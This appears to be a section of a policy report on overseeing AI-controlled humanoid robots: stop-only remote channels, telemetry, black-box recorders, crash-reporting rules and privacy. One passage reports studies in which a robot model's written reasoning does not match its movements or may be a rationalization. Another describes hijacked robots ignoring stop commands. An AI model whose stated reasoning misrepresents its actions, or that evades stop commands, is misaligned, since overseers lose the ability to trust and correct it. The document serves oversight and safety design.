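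The second flaw is also a risk for robots that compute onboard, because an infected robot can infect another one nearby without an internet connection. An attacker with full control of the main computer can also make the robot ignore stop commands and reject the maker's corrections. One security specialist advised owners to keep their Unitree robots on isolated networks. This is reasonable protection, but it also prevents the maker from stopping the robots remotely. Researchers have given such problems less attention than collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

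An intruder who can steer robots is more dangerous than one who can only stop them. Someone steering 10,000 home robots could use them to injure people or open doors. An intruder who can only stop robots couldn't use them as weapons, but could still do real damage by halting a hospital's delivery robots or demanding a ransom from a factory.

Dividing the power to stop a fleet among several organizations reduces the danger further. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of stealing any one organization's key in a given year, and each organization is unreachable 5% of the time. If one organization holds the only key, attackers have a 1% chance of gaining the power to stop the fleet that year, and 5% of the time nobody legitimate can stop it. If three organizations hold keys and any two together can order a stop, those figures fall to about 0.03% and 0.7%. The 1% and 5% are invented, and the calculation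 assumes that thefts and outages at each organization are independent, so three keys on the same company's servers would add much less protection.

### How to build a channel that can only stop

The stop command should go to the independent safety controller, and the main computer should not be able to block it. The controller would accept only one kind of message, containing the robot's identity, a serial number and a digital signature. The signature proves who sent the message, and the serial number prevents an attacker from recording a message and sending it again. The message has no field for a speed, direction or destination, so it can only start a routine that the maker stored in the robot, such as standing still, putting down the load, sitting and then cutting the power.

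Ideally the controller can make the robot sit down without help from the main computer, in case an attacker controls that computer. If it can't, it should allow a few seconds for a normal stop and then cut the power, whether or not the robot has stopped. The robot may fall, but in an emergency that is usually better than leaving it under the attacker's control.

Digit already has part of this design, since it uses a protocol called FailSafe over EtherCAT for its safety messages. Such protocols add check codes and time limits, so a damaged or late message leads to a safe state. They protect against accidental wiring faults but not deliberate forgery, so a remote channel also needs signatures.

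Software updates and commands to restart or relocate the robot could also turn a stop channel back into a steering channel. If the key that stops the robot can also install software on the safety controller, someone who steals it can rewrite the rules and then drive the robot. Updates therefore need a different key, and preferably a person pressing a button on the machine. EU rules allow a remote supervisor to restart or relocate a machine, which makes sense for a tractor in a distant field. In a home or factory, it would be safer if a person beside the robot had to restart it, and if the robot used its onboard sensors to choose its own path to a safe place.

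A stop-only channel still can't reach an offline robot, so a maker could combine it with a permission to operate that lasts a week and renews every day. If an attacker shut down the renewal server, the maker would have at least six days to repair it before any connected robot stopped. However, a faulty robot that went offline could also keep working for up to a week unless someone nearby pressed its stop button.

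## Who can see what a deployed robot does?

A company that runs a robot's model on a server receives the camera images and computes the movements, so it could keep a detailed record of what the robot did. If the model runs onboard, outsiders learn only what the maker built the robot to record or send. Either way, regulators and injured people may learn very little, because the company usually decides what to keep and who sees it.

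### What each arrangement reveals

The table assumes that the robot uploads only what its models need. "Server" means whoever runs the model on the server, which could be a model developer, the robot's maker or the factory that owns the robot.

| What someone could monitor | All models remote | Remote planner, onboard action | All models onboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Server receives a steady stream | Server receives a picture each time it plans | Stay in the robot |
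| Sound | Server receives it if speech recognition is remote | Same | Stays in the robot |
| Instructions | Server receives them | Server receives them | Stay in the robot |
| Written plans | Server has them, if the model writes any | Server has them | Stay in the robot, if the model writes any |
| Action commands | Server computes them | Stay in the robot | Stay in the robot |
| Joint movements | Server receives joint positions with each request, but not in between | Mostly stay in the robot | Stay in the robot |
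| Incidents | Server may have pictures from just before and after | Server may have an occasional picture | Known only to people nearby, unless the robot records them |

A remote planner receives much less information about what a robot does than a remote action model does. If a home robot works two hours a day and requests 300 plans in that time, the server gets a picture every 24 seconds on average, so a robot can knock over a child and help the child up between pictures.

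A company can also receive a robot's data without storing or understanding it. The server can delete each image once the robot has moved. If the company keeps the images, 10,000 home robots working two hours a day would produce 20,000 hours of video a day, which would take 2,500 people an eight-hour shift to watch. An AI model could screen the video instead, but an image of a robot's hand on someone's arm doesn't show how hard the hand is pressing.

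A server's record of its commands can differ from what the robot did. The robot often discards the end of an action chunk when a newer one arrives, and onboard controllers can change the remaining actions to keep the robot balanced. If an arm pushes against a person, the command may give a position the arm never reached, which only the robot's own joint measurements would show.

### How much data there is to keep

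Video takes up nearly all the space. At 6.5 Mbps, the lowest video rate in the Berkeley and Microsoft tests, one hour comes to:

6.5 megabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte × 3,600 seconds ≈ 2.9 GB

At 100 Mbps, the rate for lossless compression, a robot produces 45 gigabytes an hour. A home robot that works 730 hours a year would produce 2.1 terabytes a year at the lower rate and 33 at the higher one. A factory robot that works 4,000 hours would produce about 12 terabytes at the lower rate and 180 at the higher one.

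A maker could keep a complete record of a robot's movements and plans in about 2% of the space that the most compressed video needs. Recording three measurements from each of 30 joints 50 times a second takes about 65 MB an hour, at 4 bytes per measurement, and a 50-character command every second adds less than 0.2 MB. Without video, though, an investigator might know that the arm hit something at 10:42 but not whether it was a cupboard or a person.

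Makers have a commercial reason to keep video anyway, because they can use it to train robot models. According to *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (2026), a Chinese government research academy estimates that these models need about 10 million hours of real training data, while at most 1 million hours of high-quality data exist worldwide. The 10,000 home robots in the example would record 7.3 million hours a year. A maker that collects video for training may not plan to check it for accidents.

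### Four ways to keep watch

A maker can have the robot upload everything it records, or only short clips when it detects something unusual. The maker can also fit an onboard recorder that overwrites its oldest data, or have the robot send a daily summary with figures such as the number of dropped objects. The table compares these methods for a home robot that works two hours a day and records video at 6.5 Mbps. It assumes that the robot uploads five one-minute clips a day under the clip method and that the recorder holds 25 hours.

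| Method | Sent per day | Slow drift in behavior | A single injury | The same error across a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous upload | 5.9 GB | Visible if the company keeps old video and compares it | Recorded, unless the robot was offline | Visible if the company looks for it |
| Event-triggered upload | 0.24 GB | Usually missed, because no single moment is unusual | Missed if the robot doesn't notice it | Visible if the trigger recognizes the error |
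| Onboard recorder | Nothing | Missed once the robot overwrites its earlier behavior | Recorded, if someone retrieves the data in time | Missed unless someone compares many recorders |
| Daily summary | A few kilobytes | Visible if the summary includes the right measurement | Too little detail to explain it | Visible if the summary includes the right measurement |

Drift is most likely in robots that keep learning while they work. Suppose a robot starts out staying 50 centimeters away from people, and that distance shrinks by 1% a week. After a year it passes them at 30 centimeters, though no day looked different from the one before. A summary that included the average distance would show a trend that collision counts alone would not.

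An error can also be too rare for any one owner to notice a pattern. If a faulty update makes robots drop a hot pan once in 10,000 working hours, a home robot that works two hours a day will do so about every 14 years, while a fleet of 10,000 such robots will do so about twice a day. Each family would probably think it had been unlucky, and only somebody who collected reports from many homes would suspect the update.

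Uploads also stop when the robot loses its connection. It can store clips and summaries and send them later, but they never arrive if its owner deliberately keeps it offline. An onboard recorder keeps working offline, so it is the only one of these methods that reliably covers a robot that is highly capable without a connection. Combining a recorder with daily summaries would cover most of the cases in the table while sending almost no data.

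### Is a written plan good evidence of why a robot moved?

Some robot models write out their reasoning before they act. The text is a convenient record because it is easy to store and anyone can read it. Experiments show that it can influence what the robot does, but also that it can be a poor guide to the movement that follows.

The best evidence that written reasoning affects a robot's movements comes from *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers edited the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters, in simulation. When they replaced the object in the instruction with a wrong one, the success rate fell by about 86 percentage points. Adding correct reasoning to the wrong instruction recovered 48 of those points. With a correct instruction and altered reasoning, success fell by 21 points. The instruction therefore had a strong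 effect too. Because the reasoning affects the movements, anyone who can change its text can misdirect the robot, so a useful log has to store the exact text that reached the part of the model that produces actions.

A robot can write a correct plan and still make the wrong movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 to write plans and found that on familiar simulated tasks the plans were always correct. Most failures happened because the part of the model that produces actions didn't follow the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese. Someone reading only the plan would think the robot had picked up the soup.

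A model can also write a plausible explanation for a movement it chose for other reasons. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared a self-driving model before and after training that rewarded better driving. In 200 scenes, its planned paths often became more accurate even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The sample is small, and the researchers call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. They argue that even text that matches the movement perfectly may be a rationalization. A better test is to change the scene and check whether the movement changes as the explanation implies. If a car changes lanes because of a fallen tree, it should drive straight on when someone edits the tree out of the picture.

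Many robots produce no such text. Trinh and colleagues point out that some models reason in predicted images or in latent states (internal numbers), and that text is the only form of reasoning a person can read and rewrite. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several 2026 models that reason in latent states. Speed is one reason to avoid text, especially onboard.

The action layer also works in much finer detail than any plan. In a robot like Helix 02, a plan that changed once a second would cover 200 sets of joint targets. A plan such as "put the cup in the bin" therefore doesn't explain why the robot's elbow hit somebody on the way.

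Investigators could learn more by running the model again. They would need the same weights, camera images, instruction and joint positions, and the random numbers the model started denoising from. They could then edit the images to move or remove a person and see whether the robot's movement would have changed. This works for both onboard and remote models, but only if the maker keeps every version of the weights it has installed and lets investigators use them.

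### What Unitree's G1 sent to outside servers

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) is the most detailed study so far of what data a commercial humanoid sends out. Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics, took apart a Unitree G1 and captured its messages before the robot encrypted them. Although the software that moves the robot runs on the robot's own processor, the G1 connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting up and sent a status report every 300 seconds. The study places both servers in China.

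The reports contained battery voltages, the body's tilt, the position and temperature of the joints, and a list of running programs. The study found no notice to the operator, no request for consent and no way to opt out. If someone stopped the reporting program, the robot restarted it.

The evidence that the G1 also sent out sound or video is much weaker. The report's summary claims that it did, but the sample message contains neither. A shorter paper in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), describes a program that continuously captures sound and software that can stream video to a cloud service, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any sound or video left the robot.

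The robot probably didn't send video over the two measured connections, because it sent too little data. In ten minutes it sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, or about 2.5 kilobits per second. Ten minutes of video at 6.5 Mbps would have taken about 490 MB. The report also gives a rate of 1.03 Mbps for the same connection, which over ten minutes would have come to 77 MB, about 400 times the measured total. That rate may describe short bursts. The measurements don't cover a separate connection for the robot's chat function, which could have carried transcripts of conversations.

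Alias Robotics develops the security software that both papers recommend, so it benefits if readers are alarmed. But the captured messages are specific enough for others to check. Unitree's statement later that month, as IEEE Spectrum quotes it, acknowledged "network-related issues" but didn't mention telemetry.

The study shows that a maker can still collect data from a robot that runs its software onboard, though this data might do little to help the public. A maker can use these reports to see which batteries are wearing out and which joints overheat. But if an arm hit someone during a half-second movement, the chance that a report would fall within that movement is about 1 in 600. The reports contain no images or instructions. They go to the company's servers, and there is no sign that any safety authority sees them.

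### Existing duties to record and report

Aircraft and cars already carry recorders. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough for a car crash, which is sudden and easy for sensors to detect. But if a robot left a towel on a stove an hour before a fire, a recording of the 30 seconds before the fire would not show it.

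UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems require cars to log when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. Robots need a similar log, because an onboard model, a remote model and a human operator may all control the same machine on the same day. Recording each change of control would take only a few bytes.

No comparable recorder is standard in robots, but the British research project RoboTIPS has proposed one. Its "ethical black box" would store sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's high-level decisions, and overwrite the oldest data. The project wrote a draft standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), and presented it to robotics experts and policymakers, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. The hardware can be simple. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022)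 describes another project's prototype, which used a Raspberry Pi and stored its log on a memory card. An ordinary card is easy to remove or destroy, so a recorder for accident investigations would need a sturdier case.

RoboTIPS has also staged accidents to test how investigators would use the data. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it using the recorder's data and witness interviews. Investigators will probably need both after a real accident, because a log can show that an arm moved but not what the person beside it was trying to do.

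Crash reporting, unlike a recorder, can work even if the machine stores nothing. Since 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Under the current rules, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an air bag or involved hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated driving, companies must also file a monthly report that covers many crashes with only property damage. The duty applies however the company learns of the crash, including from a news story or a lawsuit. A similar rule for robots would therefore cover even those that run their models onboard and send nothing to their makers.

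NHTSA estimates that these reports take 19,208 hours of work a year, or about ten full-time jobs across all companies. To limit that burden, the agency refused to require reports of near-misses, which could reveal a dangerous fault before anyone was hurt. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticizes the current program for doing too little about underreporting. Robots could make this problem worse, because a serious car crash usually brings the police, while a home robot's maker may never learn that it bruised someone. If the law requires companies to report what they know but doesn't require them to record anything, a company can file fewer reports by collecting less data.

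Some general reporting duties already apply to robots. US employers must report a worker's hospitalization within 24 hours, and makers of consumer products must report serious hazards. Neither duty was designed to establish which model was controlling a robot or whether other robots have the same fault. The EU rules on machine logs come closer to doing this, but most have not yet taken effect.

China is building the most complete system for identifying humanoid robots. Under an industry standard from June 2026, each robot gets a 29-character identity code that stays with it until it is scrapped. By that month, the registry had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots, according to Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026). Xie Shaofeng, who heads the standards committee, said that without a trustworthy chain of data it is hard to tell whether the user or the product caused an accident. The code can link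 an accident to the right maker, model and spare parts, but it can't establish the cause by itself.

On December 2, China's industry ministry, MIIT, proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on data recording. They are at a very early stage, and MIIT asked for comments by December 9 on the plan to write them (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). The proposed ethics standard would require consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and time limits on stored data, according to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026). Those limits could conflict with the recording standard if investigators need old data.

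### Keeping a record without exposing the household

A recorder that can be used to explain an accident in a home also films the people who live there. The RoboTIPS researchers wrote in The Next Web (2022) that their black box stores everything the robot acts on, which can include voices and images. Privacy law limits what a company may do with such recordings, but a robot can also be designed so that the company never has them.

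The simplest design keeps the recording inside the robot. At 6.5 Mbps, 25 hours of video take 73 GB, which fits on an inexpensive memory card and covers almost two weeks of a home robot's work. To make tampering detectable, the robot could send out a digital fingerprint of the recording every minute. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the images, but it won't match the recording if someone edits the video later. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for two hours of video come to less than 4 KB. They can't prove that the original recording was accurate. An attacker who controls the main computer could supply false data, so the recorder should get its data directly from the cameras and joints.

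Someone then has to decide who may open the recording. If the owner can open it alone, a controlling husband could use the robot to spy on his wife. If the maker can open it alone, the household must again trust the company. The recorder could encrypt its data so that opening it takes two keys, one held by the owner and one by an independent investigator. But when a guest is injured, the owner may have good reason to withhold their key, so a court would need a way to replace it. The robot also needs a button that stops the recorder from overwriting its data, since the injured person may not find a lawyer within two weeks.

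Access after an incident doesn't help with problems that nobody has noticed. To look for those, independent auditors could inspect summaries and a random sample of recordings from households that agree to take part. Random sampling will usually miss rare errors. If a fault appears once in 10,000 hours, auditors who watch 100 hours have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 hours. Auditors would do better to look for gradual changes in the robots' behavior and check whether the maker's incident reports match what the robots recorded.

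Different kinds of data could also be kept for different lengths of time. A robot could erase video after two weeks but keep joint measurements for a year, which would help investigators find a slow change without keeping pictures of anyone's bedroom. Joint measurements still carry some privacy risk, because they show when the robot worked, which gives clues about when the family was home.
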